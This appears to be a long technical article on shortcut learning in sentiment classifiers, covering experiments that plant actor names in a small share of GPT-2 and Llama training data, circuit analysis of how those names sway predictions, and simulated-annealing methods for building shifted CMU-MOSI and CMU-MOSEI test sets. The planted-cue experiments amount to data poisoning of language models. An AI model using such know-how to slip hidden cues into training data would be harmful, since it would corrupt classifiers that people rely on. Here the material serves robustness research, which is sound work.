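An actor who doesn't match the sentiment lowers accuracy by 29.8 points on positive reviews and 36.5 on negative ones, an average of 33. With the "good" actor in a negative review, the model is wrong twice as often as it is right. (The paper at one point gives the planted share as 0.03 per cent, or 72 reviews, but 72 of 24,862 is 0.3 per cent, the figure it uses elsewhere.)

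An ordinary test set would hardly reveal this shortcut. If the name also occurs in 0.3 per cent of the test reviews, the shortcut can change overall accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, and the change would be an increase.

Eshuijs and colleagues also varied the share of reviews with a planted name. They report that even 0.1 per cent has a significant effect, but their results vary between pairs of actors. The next table gives the change in accuracy on negative reviews, in percentage points, when the "good" actor replaces the original one.

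| Share of training reviews | Morgan Freeman | Meryl Streep | Tom Hanks | Cate Blanchett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | +1.3 | +2.1 | −0.7 | −5.5 |
| 0.03% | +0.7 | −0.8 | +0.5 | −7.2 |
| 0.1% | −15.9 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −14.9 |
| 0.3% | −24.1 | −51.3 | −41.0 | −29.6 |
| 1% | −81.8 | −67.8 | −70.3 | −73.1 |

At 0.1 per cent, two of the four models rely on the name and the other two ignore it. At 0.3 per cent, all four rely on it, to very different degrees. Eshuijs and colleagues write that at 1 per cent the model misclassifies every review with a mismatched actor, but the exact figure for negative reviews is between 93 and 99 per cent. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

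The planted names in these experiments perfectly predicted a review's class, which natural words almost never do. In a further test at a frequency of 0.1 per cent, Eshuijs and colleagues let each name appear in the "wrong" class too. When 80 per cent of a name's reviews belonged to its usual class (a φ of (0.8, 0.2)), mismatched names still lowered accuracy by 4 points. They did not test cues that are weaker but far more common, such as the word "movie".

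Their design probably exaggerates the effect on normal reviews. Two sentences often contain little evidence of the reviewer's opinion, and GPT-2 correctly classified only 77 per cent of the versions with original names, whereas BERT correctly classifies about 94 per cent of full IMDB reviews. A cue matters most when the rest of the text is ambiguous, so the result is more relevant to the short clips of CMU-MOSI than to full film reviews.

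### Where in the network the name acts

The GPT-2 model in this experiment has twelve layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones, and a component called an MLP transforms each word's representation separately. Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find the components that carry the shortcut. They ran the model on positive reviews containing the "bad" actor's name, then on the same reviews with a random name of the same length in its place, and stored the internal values from the second run. Then they repeated the first run, replacing one component's output with its stored value. If this changes the gap between the model's scores for "positive" and "negative", the component carries some of the name's effect.

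A few attention heads in the last two layers had by far the largest direct effect, and no MLP had a significant one. Eshuijs and colleagues traced where these heads got their information and found that the MLP in the first layer mattered most. They propose that early MLPs add learned features to the representation of the name, and the late heads read those features and push the output towards a label.

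To test this explanation, they copied only these parts of the computation from a run with the "bad" actor into a run with a random name. Accuracy on positive reviews was 83.1 per cent with the random name and 63.5 per cent with the "bad" actor. Copying these parts lowered the random-name accuracy to 72.1 per cent, so the circuit accounts for a little over half of the drop. The rest must come from other parts of the network.

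Switching off the late heads reduced the average accuracy drop caused by mismatched names from 30 points to 6, with almost no change in accuracy on reviews with their original names. Accuracy recovered almost completely on positive reviews with the "bad" actor, but negative reviews with the "good" actor still showed an 11-point drop.

Eshuijs and colleagues describe the model as deciding before it has processed the whole review, but it seems more accurate to say that a name contributes a fixed push towards one label, which the rest of the text may or may not outweigh. GPT-2 can represent a word using only that word and the text before it. If a reviewer writes that they were excited to see Morgan Freeman and then fell asleep, the information the heads take from his name can't reflect what comes after it. But the heads deliver this information at the end of the prompt, where evidence from the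 rest of the review also arrives.

The same analysis gives less certain results for natural cues. Eshuijs and colleagues scored the words of some unaltered reviews by how much label information the heads read from them. In one negative review, "director" scored highest, in a sentence that blames the director for a terrible film. The classifier could be using "director" as a shortcut, or its representation of "director" could contain the meaning of "blame" and "terrible", which come before it. They acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

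### Why a model learns a cue it does not need

Standard training adjusts a model in whatever direction lowers the average loss. The simplest case is a logistic classifier, which gives each word a weight w, adds up the weights of the words in a text and converts the total into a probability p that the text is positive. For one word's weight, the slope of the average loss L is

∂L/∂w = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

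Here n is the number of training examples, the sum runs over the examples that contain the word, and yᵢ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. Before training, every pᵢ is 0.5. If m examples contain the word and a share q of them are positive, the slope is (m/n)(0.5 − q). It is zero only if the word appears in as many positive examples as negative ones.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 clips. "Movie" occurs in 1,000 of them, 30 per cent of which are positive, and "terrible" occurs in 100, 5 per cent of which are positive. The slope is 0.02 for "movie" and 0.0045 for "terrible", so the first training step lowers the weight of "movie" more than four times as much, although "terrible" is a much better cue when it occurs.

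Later training steps can correct some of this. A word's weight stops changing when the average prediction for the clips that contain it equals their actual share of positives, which is 30 per cent for "movie". If the words that express sentiment produced that average alone, "movie" could have a weight of zero. In practice, a classifier's predictions are uncertain for many clips, partly because "terrible" can't help with the 9,900 clips that don't contain it, so a negative weight for "movie" still reduces the loss.

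Large networks are much more complicated, but with the usual loss function their updates also depend on the error pᵢ − yᵢ. The formula also fits the results for planted actors' names, whose influence depended on how often they occurred (m/n) and should shrink as q approaches 0.5. Ease of detection matters too. Liusie and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models tended to rely on spurious features that were easy to extract, and an actor's name is much easier to detect than irony. Pretraining may help because the model starts with good representations of words that express sentiment, so its errors shrink before neutral words gain much weight. That would explain why BERT's bias towards stop words is mild.

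### Large language models

Large language models, as well as BERT, can learn a dataset's shortcuts during fine-tuning. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) added the word "honestly" to none of the one-star Yelp reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. They then tested the models on reviews with the same pattern and on reviews with the pattern reversed. The scores are macro F1, a measure of accuracy that weights every class equally and has a maximum of 1.

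| Model | Same pattern | Reversed pattern | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.625 | 0.314 | 0.31 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.514 | 0.472 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.723 | 0.161 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.555 | 0.456 | 0.10 |

The three Llama models, released by Meta, have 7 to 13 billion parameters, many times more than BERT. Two of them are much less affected by the reversal, but the largest has the largest fall. Zhou and colleagues do not mark that fall as statistically significant, so the result may have varied widely between runs. On a dataset of emotions, the same planted word lowered the score of Llama 2 7B by 0.32 and that of Llama 2 13B by only 0.11, so there is no clear trend with size. The small fall for Llama 2 7B on Yelp may also mean that it learned less from the training data in general, since it scored well below BERT when the pattern held.

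Zhou and colleagues also weakened the cue by multiplying all the probabilities of adding "honestly" by 0.8. In BERT, the word's average contribution to a five-star prediction then fell by two thirds, from 1.58 to 0.53. Yet φ for "honestly" doesn't change if the ratings are equally common, because the word still occurs in the five classes in the same proportions. The word's absence became less informative, because a fifth of the five-star reviews now lack it, whereas none did before. A model can exploit a word's absence, but φ doesn't measure this because it describes only the examples that contain the word.

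A model can also learn to use a topic as a cue for sentiment. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score and all others had low or middling scores. On test data with this correlation reversed, the model was less accurate than one trained without the correlation. Their prompts listed the topics in each review, which made the cue easier to find. They recovered most of the lost accuracy by stating in the training prompts that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment. Supplying the rule in the prompt apparently reduced the training pressure on the model to learn it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a similar training set of 4,038 reviews, from which a model learns to predict positive sentiment when "ambiance"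 appears.

In few-shot use, a user puts a few labelled examples in the prompt and the model's parameters do not change, so any shortcut learned this way comes from those examples. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) describes experiments that plant shortcuts in the prompt. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists letters, numbers, negation words and repeated sentences among the cues that models can pick up from examples, which lowers their performance. Chance matters more here than the correlations in the full dataset. If a neutral word occurs in three unrelated examples and the two classes are equally common, there is a one in four chance that all three have the same label.

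In zero-shot use, the prompt contains only an instruction and the text to classify. A model that has never trained on CMU-MOSEI can't have learned the link between "movie" and negative labels from that dataset, but it may have learned similar associations from its pretraining text, which can include film reviews. Cate Blanchett's name could be an example. It lowered GPT-2's accuracy on negative reviews by 5.5 points even when the planted share was 0.01 per cent, or two or three reviews. But this result comes from a single training run, and genuine reviews of her films in the training set could have had the same effect.

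In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested existing models on the sentiment of tweets without training them further. They varied the wording of the instruction rather than the tweets. The score of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, fell from 0.85 to 0.48 when the instruction followed a sentence pattern typical of a different kind of task. Llama 4 Maverick's results were erratic, with a score of 0.33 for sensibly reworded instructions and 0.83 for incoherent ones. All eight of its scores on this task are multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests very few test prompts. These experiments show that the form of an instruction can affect a sentiment prediction, but they do not address neutral words in the text itself.

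No published study appears to have tested the strongest models of 2026 for reliance on such words. The clearest measurements for large language models come from fine-tuned Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and they cover words and topics that the researchers had made to correlate with the label.

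## How does simulated annealing build an out-of-distribution test set?

Sun and colleagues changed only which clips in CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI are used for training and which for testing, whereas experiments with planted words change the training data itself. The clips and their labels stay the same. The program divides a dataset into two parts. The IID part later supplies the training, validation and IID test sets, and the OOD part becomes the shifted test set.

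The program works as follows:

1. It splits the clips at random into an IID part and an OOD part.
2. It computes φ for every word in each part.
3. It computes a score, V, which is low when φ differs between the parts by the amount the researchers want.
4. It swaps some clips between the parts and computes V again.
5. It keeps the new split if V has not risen. If V has risen, it keeps the new split with a certain probability and otherwise goes back to the old one.
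6. After a fixed number of swaps it lowers the "temperature", a number that controls how readily it keeps a worse split, and returns to step 4.

### What the score rewards

The score is

V = ‖ |φ_iid − φ_ood| − |φ_Δ| ‖₁

Here φ_iid and φ_ood are the class shares of every word in the two parts, and φ_Δ is the difference the researchers want between them. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of all the entries, one for each word and class. V is zero when every word's shares differ between the parts by exactly the desired amount.

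Sun and colleagues call φ_Δ the pre-defined distribution difference, but they do not give its value, so anyone who wants to repeat their search has to guess it. The same program produces very different splits depending on φ_Δ. If every entry of φ_Δ is zero, V falls as the two parts become more alike, and the search ends with a test set that matches the training data even better than a random one would. If every entry is one, V keeps falling as the parts become more different. With a value in between, the score also penalises words that differ too much. Sun and colleagues say that they want each word's distribution to be "as different as possible" from the one in training, which suggests a large φ_Δ.

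The score uses only the absolute value of each difference, so it ignores the direction. Suppose "movie" is 60 per cent negative in the IID part and the desired difference is 0.3. The score is the same whether "movie" is 30 per cent or 90 per cent negative in the OOD part. Compared with an IID test, a model that treats "movie" as a negative sign will make more mistakes at 30 per cent and fewer at 90 per cent. A low V therefore guarantees that the links between words and labels have changed, but not that every change makes a model's learned shortcuts less accurate.

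V also has no term that keeps the class balance the same in both parts. If 55 per cent of IID clips and 80 per cent of OOD clips are positive, every word unrelated to sentiment will differ by about 0.25 between the parts, even though no word's relation to the label has changed. This may be an easy way for the search to lower V, because all the words in a clip share its label, so moving a positive clip into the OOD part shifts them all in the same direction. Sun and colleagues report the sizes of the resulting sets but not their class shares, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift came from a change in class balance.

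The formula gives all words equal weight. Most distinct words in CMU-MOSI are rare, so if V really covers the whole vocabulary, rare words make up most of the sum. Their shares also change most with each swap. Exchanging one clip that contains a word for another with the opposite label changes the word's share by 0.5 if it occurs in two clips of the OOD part, but by only 0.005 if it occurs in 200. The search will therefore noticeably shift the share of a common word such as "movie" only if many swaps happen to change it in the same direction. A word that occurs only once in the whole dataset is always missing from one of the two parts, where its φ is zero divided by zero, and the paper doesn't explain how the program treats such words.

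### Why the search sometimes keeps a worse split

There are too many possible splits to minimise V by computing it for each one. CMU-MOSI has 93 videos, and there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 12 of them for the OOD part. At a million splits per second, a computer would need about 13 years to score them all. For CMU-MOSEI, the number of ways to choose 330 videos out of 2,814 has about 440 digits.

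An approach that takes less computation is to start from a random split and keep only the swaps that lower V. But this greedy search stops at the first split that no single swap can improve, and a much better split may be several swaps away. To reach it, the search has to pass through splits worse than its current one.

Simulated annealing permits such detours, mostly early on. It takes its name from metallurgy, where heating a metal and letting it cool slowly changes its physical properties. If a swap raises the score from V to V_new, the standard rule keeps it with probability

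exp( −(V_new − V) / τ )

where τ is the temperature. The probability is close to one if the rise is small compared with τ and close to zero if the rise is large. As τ falls, the search becomes more and more like the greedy one.

For example, suppose there are ten clips, and "movie" appears in three negative and four positive ones. The IID part holds seven clips and the OOD part holds three. The desired difference for "movie" is 0.8 in each class, and for simplicity, V covers only this word.

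The random split puts two negative and three positive "movie" clips in the IID part, and one of each in the OOD part. φ, written as (negative, positive), is (0.4, 0.6) in the IID part and (0.5, 0.5) in the OOD part. The shares differ by 0.1 in each class, so V = |0.1 − 0.8| + |0.1 − 0.8| = 1.4.

The program now swaps the negative "movie" clip in the OOD part for a positive one from the IID part. This changes φ to (0.6, 0.4) in the IID part and (0, 1) in the OOD part. The difference is now 0.6 and V falls to 0.4, so the program keeps the swap.

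Next, the program swaps one of the two positive "movie" clips in the OOD part for a clip without the word. The IID part now has three negative and three positive "movie" clips, so its φ is (0.5, 0.5), while the OOD part has a single positive one. The difference shrinks to 0.5 and V rises to 0.6, which is 0.2 worse. At a temperature of 0.5, it keeps this swap with probability exp(−0.2/0.5), or about 0.67.

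A greedy search would have rejected the worse split. From V = 0.4, it can only improve by adding a third positive "movie" clip to the OOD part, which gives V = 0.1. Every swap after that raises V or leaves it the same, so the greedy search can never reach zero. Simulated annealing, which kept the worse split, can reach zero in two more steps by exchanging the positive "movie" clip in the OOD part for a negative one and then adding another negative one.

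| Split | "Movie" clips in the OOD part | φ in the IID part | φ in the OOD part | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 1 negative, 1 positive | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.4 |
| After swap 1 | 2 positive | (0.6, 0.4) | (0, 1) | 0.4 |
| After swap 2, which is worse | 1 positive | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 0.6 |
| After swap 3 | 1 negative | (0.33, 0.67) | (1, 0) | 0.27 |
| After swap 4 | 2 negative | (0.2, 0.8) | (1, 0) | 0 |
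| Where the greedy search gets stuck | 3 positive | (0.75, 0.25) | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

In the best split, "movie" leans positive in training and negative in the test set, and in the greedy split it is the other way round. Either split would expose a model that had learned to rely on the word. But "movie" was nearly balanced among the ten clips (three negative and four positive), so in both cases the search created most of the correlation in the training data.

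### Settings

Sun and colleagues set the number of iterations to 800 and the starting temperature to 0.5, and they multiply the temperature by 0.99 at each cooling step. The printed algorithm has two nested loops and uses the same symbol for the length of both. If both loops run 800 times, the program makes 800 swaps at each temperature and 640,000 in all. The next table shows how the chance of keeping a worse split falls as the program runs.

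| Coolings so far | Temperature | Chance of keeping a rise of 0.2 | Chance of keeping a rise of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 67% | 14% |
| 100 | 0.183 | 34% | 0.4% |
| 200 | 0.067 | 5% | less than 1 in a million |
| 300 | 0.025 | 0.03% | practically none |

By the 300th of 800 coolings, the program rejects nearly every swap that makes the split noticeably worse, so the remaining 500 are almost a greedy search.

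Whether 0.5 is a sensible starting temperature depends on how much a typical swap changes V. V covers one word in the toy example, but in the real search it is a sum over thousands of words, and a swap affects every word in the clips that change places, including rare words whose shares can jump by 0.5. At a temperature of 0.5, the search accepts a rise of 2 only about 2 per cent of the time, so if most rises are that large, it is close to greedy from the start. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (2026) uses annealing to divide a dataset into two groups that differ as much as possible on a given score. It avoids this problem by setting the starting temperature equal to the score of its first division, so that the temperature suits the scale of the score.

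Sun and colleagues adapted their program from one for the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. The program uses three strategies for swapping clips. They cite a 1987 textbook on simulated annealing by van Laarhoven and Aarts for these strategies but do not describe them. Common moves in the travelling-salesman problem are exchanging two cities, reversing a stretch of the route and moving a stretch elsewhere. The program may apply the same moves to a list of all the clips, with the clips beyond a certain position forming the OOD part, though this is only one plausible reading of the paper. Exchanging two clips would then change the split slightly, while reversing a long stretch across the boundary would change it a lot.

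The paper is also inconsistent about when the search ends. In the text, the program runs until the difference between the parts is sufficiently close to φ_Δ, but the printed algorithm stops after a fixed number of iterations, whatever the value of V. Annealing is almost certain to find the best solution if the cooling is slow enough, but that usually takes longer than checking every possibility, so in practice it finds a good split rather than the best one. A second run from another random start would probably produce a different OOD test set. Sun and colleagues describe only one OOD test set for each dataset and task, so their results don't show how much a model's score depends on the particular split.

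### An error in the printed rule

In the printed algorithm, the program draws a random number R, which is at least 0 and less than 1, and keeps a worse split if

exp( (V_new − V) / τ ) > R

The exponent in the printed rule has the wrong sign. The program applies the rule only when V_new is larger than V, so the exponent is positive and the left-hand side is greater than 1. In the toy example it is exp(0.2/0.5), or about 1.49, which exceeds every possible R. A program that followed the printed rule would keep every new split, better or worse, and the temperature would have no effect. After 640,000 swaps, it would have shuffled the clips into another random split.

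The expression would be correct in a search for the highest score, because a worse split would then have a lower score and the exponent would be negative. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* uses it this way. Sun and colleagues may have copied the rule from a maximisation problem without reversing the sign.

The error appears to be only in the printed formula. A figure in the paper compares the training set of CMU-MOSEI with its OOD test set. For each of the most frequent words, it shows what proportion of the clips containing that word is negative and what proportion is positive. Sun and colleagues describe the distributions in the two sets as significantly different. A random split would be very unlikely to produce such a difference in frequent words, so the program that made the published split must have searched for lower values of V.

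The figure also shows that the search shifted common words, which partly resolves the worry about rare ones. It gives less information about the size of the shift across the whole vocabulary, and the paper does not report V before or after the search. The word "significantly" seems to be based on looking at the bars rather than on a statistical test.

### The resulting sets

After the search has fixed the OOD part, Sun and colleagues randomly sample an IID test set of the same size as the OOD test set from the IID part, then randomly split the remainder into 85 per cent for training and 15 per cent for validation. They choose each model's settings using the validation set, which has the same distribution as the training data, so those choices use no information about the shifted distribution.

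Sun and colleagues give the sizes of their sets in videos. *Towards Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition under Missing Modalities and Distribution Shifts* (2025), a later paper with its own splits of the two datasets, lists those sizes in clips.

| Dataset and unit | Training | Validation | IID test | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI, videos | 59 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| CMU-MOSEI, videos | 1,830 | 324 | 330 | 330 |
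| CMU-MOSI, clips (two classes and seven classes) | 1,528 | 270 | not listed | 400 |
| CMU-MOSEI, clips (two classes) | 16,957 | 1,848 | 2,467 | 1,715 |
| CMU-MOSEI, clips (seven classes) | 16,770 | 1,833 | 2,282 | 1,955 |

CMU-MOSEI has separate splits for two and seven classes because φ depends on the classes. Shifting "movie" from negative to positive does not determine how it shifts between "slightly negative" and "strongly negative". With seven classes, many of a word's shares are also based on only a few clips.

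The video and clip counts are inconsistent. For CMU-MOSI, the three sets listed in clips total 2,198, one short of the whole dataset. The IID test set's 12 videos would contain about 280 more. For CMU-MOSEI with two classes, the training videos would average 9.3 clips each and the validation videos 5.7, although both sets are supposed to be random samples from the same videos. The table's 2,814 videos are also far fewer than the 5,000 that Sun and colleagues report for CMU-MOSEI.

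One possible explanation is that the program moved single clips rather than whole videos. The algorithm swaps "samples", and elsewhere in the paper a sample is a video segment with its own label. The OOD test set also has exactly 400 clips under both labelling schemes, which would be a strange coincidence if it consisted of 12 complete videos, since the number of clips varies from video to video. The total for CMU-MOSI also supports this explanation, because setting aside 400 clips and dividing the rest 85 to 15 gives the same number.

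Whether simulated annealing moves whole videos or single clips affects what the OOD test measures. If it moves whole videos, the test set contains speakers the model has never seen, and probably a different mix of topics, so a model can do badly for reasons unrelated to word-label correlations. If it moves single clips, the same speaker can appear in both training and test, so speaker-specific cues still help the model and make the test easier.

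Because the search takes the OOD test set from a fixed pool of clips, it also changes the training data. Suppose 1,000 clips contain "movie" and 600 of them are negative. If the search puts 120 of them in the OOD set, and only 30 of those are negative, then 570 of the remaining 880 are negative, which raises the negative share from 60 per cent to about 65. The IID test set comes from the same 880 clips, so a model that treats "movie" as a sign of negative sentiment scores a little higher on it than on an ordinary random test set. Comparing IID and OOD accuracy on these splits therefore somewhat exaggerates the harm that the correlations in the original dataset would do.

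An IID test set for CMU-MOSI has only 12 videos, so it can also differ considerably from the training data by chance. *Enhancing Automated Machine Learning via Homogeneous Train-Test Splitting Methods* (2026) presents methods that do the opposite of Sun and colleagues' search, choosing splits in which the training and test data are as similar as possible. According to the paper, the benefit should be greatest for small datasets, such as two with 200 and 214 examples, because a random split of so few examples can distort the estimated distribution more. Sun and colleagues could have chosen a cleaner IID baseline for CMU-MOSI by running their own program with φ_Δ set to zero.

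### Other ways to optimise a split

Researchers had built difficult test sets from existing data before Sun and colleagues did. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) proposed adversarial splits, which make the test data as far as possible from the training data in Wasserstein distance. If we picture two distributions as piles of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels.

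Finding the split with the greatest Wasserstein distance is NP-hard, so no known method can solve large cases exactly in a reasonable time. Søgaard and colleagues approximate this split without annealing. They pick one example at random, use the cluster of examples most similar to it as the test set, and train and validate on the rest. They repeat this procedure with other starting points and average the results over five runs.

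Their distance compares texts, not labels. In CMU-MOSEI, an adversarial split might put all the videos about phones in the test set and leave the film reviews for training. The test would then show how well a model handles a new topic, but little about whether it uses "movie" as a shortcut, because the word would rarely occur. Sun and colleagues' search changes how often the word occurs with each label, which tests the shortcut more directly. It needs enough clips that combine the word with its less common label, whereas an adversarial split needs only a group of similar texts.

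Søgaard and colleagues also tested whether difficult splits give realistic estimates of performance, which Sun and colleagues did not attempt. They used seven language tasks, including tagging parts of speech, classifying news headlines and predicting emojis in tweets. For each task, they compared a model's results on several kinds of split with its results on newly collected data of a similar kind, such as tweets from the following day. Random splits overestimated performance on all seven tasks. Adversarial splits overestimated it on four and underestimated it on three, but on average their estimates were closer to the results on new data, with a mean squared error of about 0.01 compared with 0.03 for random splits.

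In the scores behind these averages, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random guessing. Headline generation and translation rating use other measures. The table shows three of the seven tasks.

| Task | Random split | Adversarial split | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting two swapped words in a sentence | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Classifying news headlines | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Predicting emojis in tweets | 0.13 | −0.04 | 0.09 |

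Even the adversarial split greatly overestimated the model's performance on new data for swapped words, but its estimate for headlines was almost exactly right. Emoji prediction is the closest of the seven tasks to sentiment classification, and its data come from a collection of tweets made for that purpose. On this task, the model scored worse than guessing on the adversarial split but had some success with new tweets, and the random split gave the better estimate. So a low score on a deliberately difficult split may not reflect how a model will do on new real data, at least in tasks like this one.

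The same approach has since spread to other tasks. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) applies it to morphological segmentation, dividing words into their meaningful parts, and maximises the distance between the distributions of those parts in training and test data. Annealing has also remained in use in sentiment analysis, but Sun and colleagues' 2023 paper on general debiasing uses it to build balanced test sets instead of shifted ones.

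*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) concludes from earlier work that the appropriate split depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who wants to know how a classifier will do on future clips should test it on newly collected ones. Søgaard and colleagues also recommend this, and suggest several differently biased splits when new data are not available. A shifted test set is more useful for comparing models that may differ in how much they rely on particular words. Running the search several times would help with this comparison, since with 12 videos or 400 clips in the OOD part of CMU-MOSI, the ranking of two similar models could easily depend on which clips the search chose.

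## How do the later test sets differ, and how far does accuracy fall on each?

Three constructions are now called OOD CMU-MOSI or OOD CMU-MOSEI. In 2022, Sun and colleagues used annealing to make shifted test sets. In 2023, Sun and colleagues made balanced test sets instead and extended the idea from words to sound and images. In 2025, *Towards Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition under Missing Modalities and Distribution Shifts* introduced a new split of both datasets.

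| | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips rearranged | whole dataset | original test set only | whole dataset |
| Aim | word-label shares differ from training | each word about equally common in each class | word and label distributions differ from training |
| Training set | new | original | new |
| CMU-MOSI test clips | 400 | not stated | 686 |
| CMU-MOSEI test clips (two classes) | 1,715 | not stated | 4,659 |

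On CMU-MOSEI, ordinary models lose about 9 points of two-class accuracy on the 2022 set, 4 on the balanced text set of 2023 and 11 on the 2025 set. Some of the variation between these drops comes from how the sets were built, so they can't be treated as three measurements of the same weakness.

### Balancing a test set by discarding clips

The 2023 sets don't change the training data. Sun and colleagues use each dataset's standard test set as the IID test set, and make the OOD test set by discarding clips from it until the words are balanced between sentiments. If 60 negative and 40 positive test clips contain "movie", discarding 20 of the negative ones leaves 40 of each, so the word no longer helps predict sentiment. Any shortcuts the test exposes are therefore ones the model learned from the original dataset, whereas the 2022 search also changed the correlations in the training data.

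Discarding a clip to balance one word also removes the clip's other words, so the program has to balance thousands of words at once. It again uses simulated annealing. Sun and colleagues refer readers to the 2022 algorithm for the details, but the objective must have changed, because the earlier search pushed word shares away from those in training and this one pushes them towards equality. They don't give a formula for the new objective.

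Balancing avoids one weakness of the 2022 score, which ignored the direction of a shift. A model that always treats "movie" as a sign of negative sentiment will be right on about half of the balanced clips containing the word, whichever class the word was associated with in training. But only fairly common words can be balanced, because a word that occurs in one clip belongs entirely to one class. If a set has equal numbers of positive and negative clips but also contains neutral ones, it is unbalanced under the negative/non-negative scheme, which groups neutral clips with positive ones. Sun and colleagues report results for both schemes on the same sets.

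The program presumably works towards a fixed size, since a search with no limit on discarding clips would do best by keeping none. Sun and colleagues do not state the sizes, but their scores on CMU-MOSI allow an estimate. Each score is an average over three training runs, so it should equal a whole number of correct answers divided by three times the number of clips. Nearly all the scores on the text set fit a size of 343 clips, exactly half of the original 686.

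### Sound and images

The 2022 sets don't test for shortcuts in sound or images, which can also mislead a model. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention*. A model called ITHP correctly classifies a CMU-MOSI clip rated −2.4 from the text alone, but misclassifies it when it also has the sound and images.

A video has no ready-made list of features, such as "blue background", that can be counted the way words can. Sun and colleagues therefore use K-means clustering to group the clips by numerical descriptions of their sound and images, which other researchers had computed. K-means places a chosen number of centre points among the data, assigns each clip to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its clips, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Sun and colleagues use 100 clusters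 for sound and 100 for images, and assume that each cluster represents one attribute.

They then equalise the classes within every cluster by random sampling. In their example, a cluster has four positive and six negative clips, so they keep all four positives and a random four of the negatives. They don't need annealing, because each clip belongs to only one cluster per modality, so discarding it does not change the balance of any other cluster.

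The fourth set balances text, sound and images together. Each clip now counts towards all of its words and two clusters, so the program uses annealing again to search for a selection that divides every word and cluster as evenly as possible. The scores on CMU-MOSI suggest that this set also has 343 clips, and that the sound and image sets have about 540 and 498.

It is doubtful that the clusters capture spurious attributes. CMU-MOSI has 686 test clips in 100 clusters, or about seven per cluster. If each clip's label were decided by a coin toss, equalising the two labels in a cluster of seven would still remove about two clips on average. The image set appears to have lost 188 of its 686 clips, or 27 per cent, roughly what chance alone would remove.

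The clusters may also capture genuine cues. Sun and colleagues give a smiling face as an example of a cue that a model should use, but their procedure would equalise a cluster of smiling speakers like any other. This is a serious possibility because the visual features commonly used for these datasets come from Facet, a program that analyses faces. If Sun and colleagues used similar features, their clusters would reflect expressions and head movements much more than the colour of a wall.

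Their most concrete evidence for a background cue is a CMU-MOSI clip of a smiling woman against a white background, which Self-MM, an ordinary model, classified as negative. They counted 35 training videos with white backgrounds, 22 mostly negative and 13 mostly positive, and concluded that the background had misled the model. But if white backgrounds were unrelated to sentiment, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in six, and the example does not show what Self-MM would have predicted with a different background.

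### The new division of 2025

*Towards Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition under Missing Modalities and Distribution Shifts* divides both datasets again because of three flaws in the earlier word-based sets.

The earlier sets provide only word-aligned data, in which the sound and image measurements are matched to individual words. Many recent models instead take unaligned data, in which each modality keeps its own timing. An unaligned CMU-MOSI example has up to 50 word pieces, 375 sound measurements and 500 image measurements. The 2025 version supplies both kinds of data, so it works with more models, but this does not affect how well it exposes word shortcuts.

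The paper also criticizes the earlier test sets for mixing IID and OOD clips, which leaves fewer OOD clips and makes the results less stable. In the 2022 two-class test set for CMU-MOSEI, 2,467 of the 4,182 clips are IID. Sun and colleagues reported IID and OOD results separately, so the mixing does not seem to have contaminated their published OOD scores. The complaint about size is fair, particularly for CMU-MOSI, where the OOD set has only 400 clips.

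The last flaw is what the paper calls "mixed sentences", transcripts that contain words from a neighbouring clip. One transcript, about contributing stock to a retirement account, ends with "this is financial", which belongs to the next clip. Another begins with "future", the last word of the previous clip. Such errors can attach a word to the wrong label, which distorts φ and gives the model misleading text. The paper describes them as frequent but gives three examples and no count. They probably occur in the training and IID test sets as well. If so, they would lower accuracy generally but wouldn't explain why it is lower on OOD clips.

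The new version has almost the same numbers of training, validation and test clips as the original datasets: 1,284, 229 and 686 for CMU-MOSI, and about 16,326, 1,871 and 4,659 for CMU-MOSEI. Like the 2022 version, it has separate splits for two-class and seven-class classification.

Neither the paper nor its appendix describes an algorithm, an objective or a target word distribution for assigning the clips, so it's impossible to tell from them whether the test sets come from annealing or some other search, though the code is public. A footnote defines OOD as a change in the distribution of words together with the resulting change in the distribution of labels. A model can therefore lose accuracy on these sets because the classes have different proportions, even if it handles every word well.

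### Accuracy on the three versions

All the models below combine text, sound and images, and none has a component designed to remove spurious correlations. Accuracies are given in per cent and falls in percentage points.

On the shifted sets of 2022, under the negative/non-negative scheme, the results were as follows.

| Model | MOSEI IID | MOSEI OOD | Fall | MOSI IID | MOSI OOD | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
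| TFN | 81.59 | 71.23 | 10.4 | 80.24 | 73.02 | 7.2 |
| LMF | 79.59 | 68.16 | 11.4 | 79.85 | 73.54 | 6.3 |
| MulT | 81.05 | 72.56 | 8.5 | 79.61 | 75.00 | 4.6 |
| MAG-BERT | 82.82 | 74.59 | 8.2 | 83.91 | 75.57 | 8.3 |
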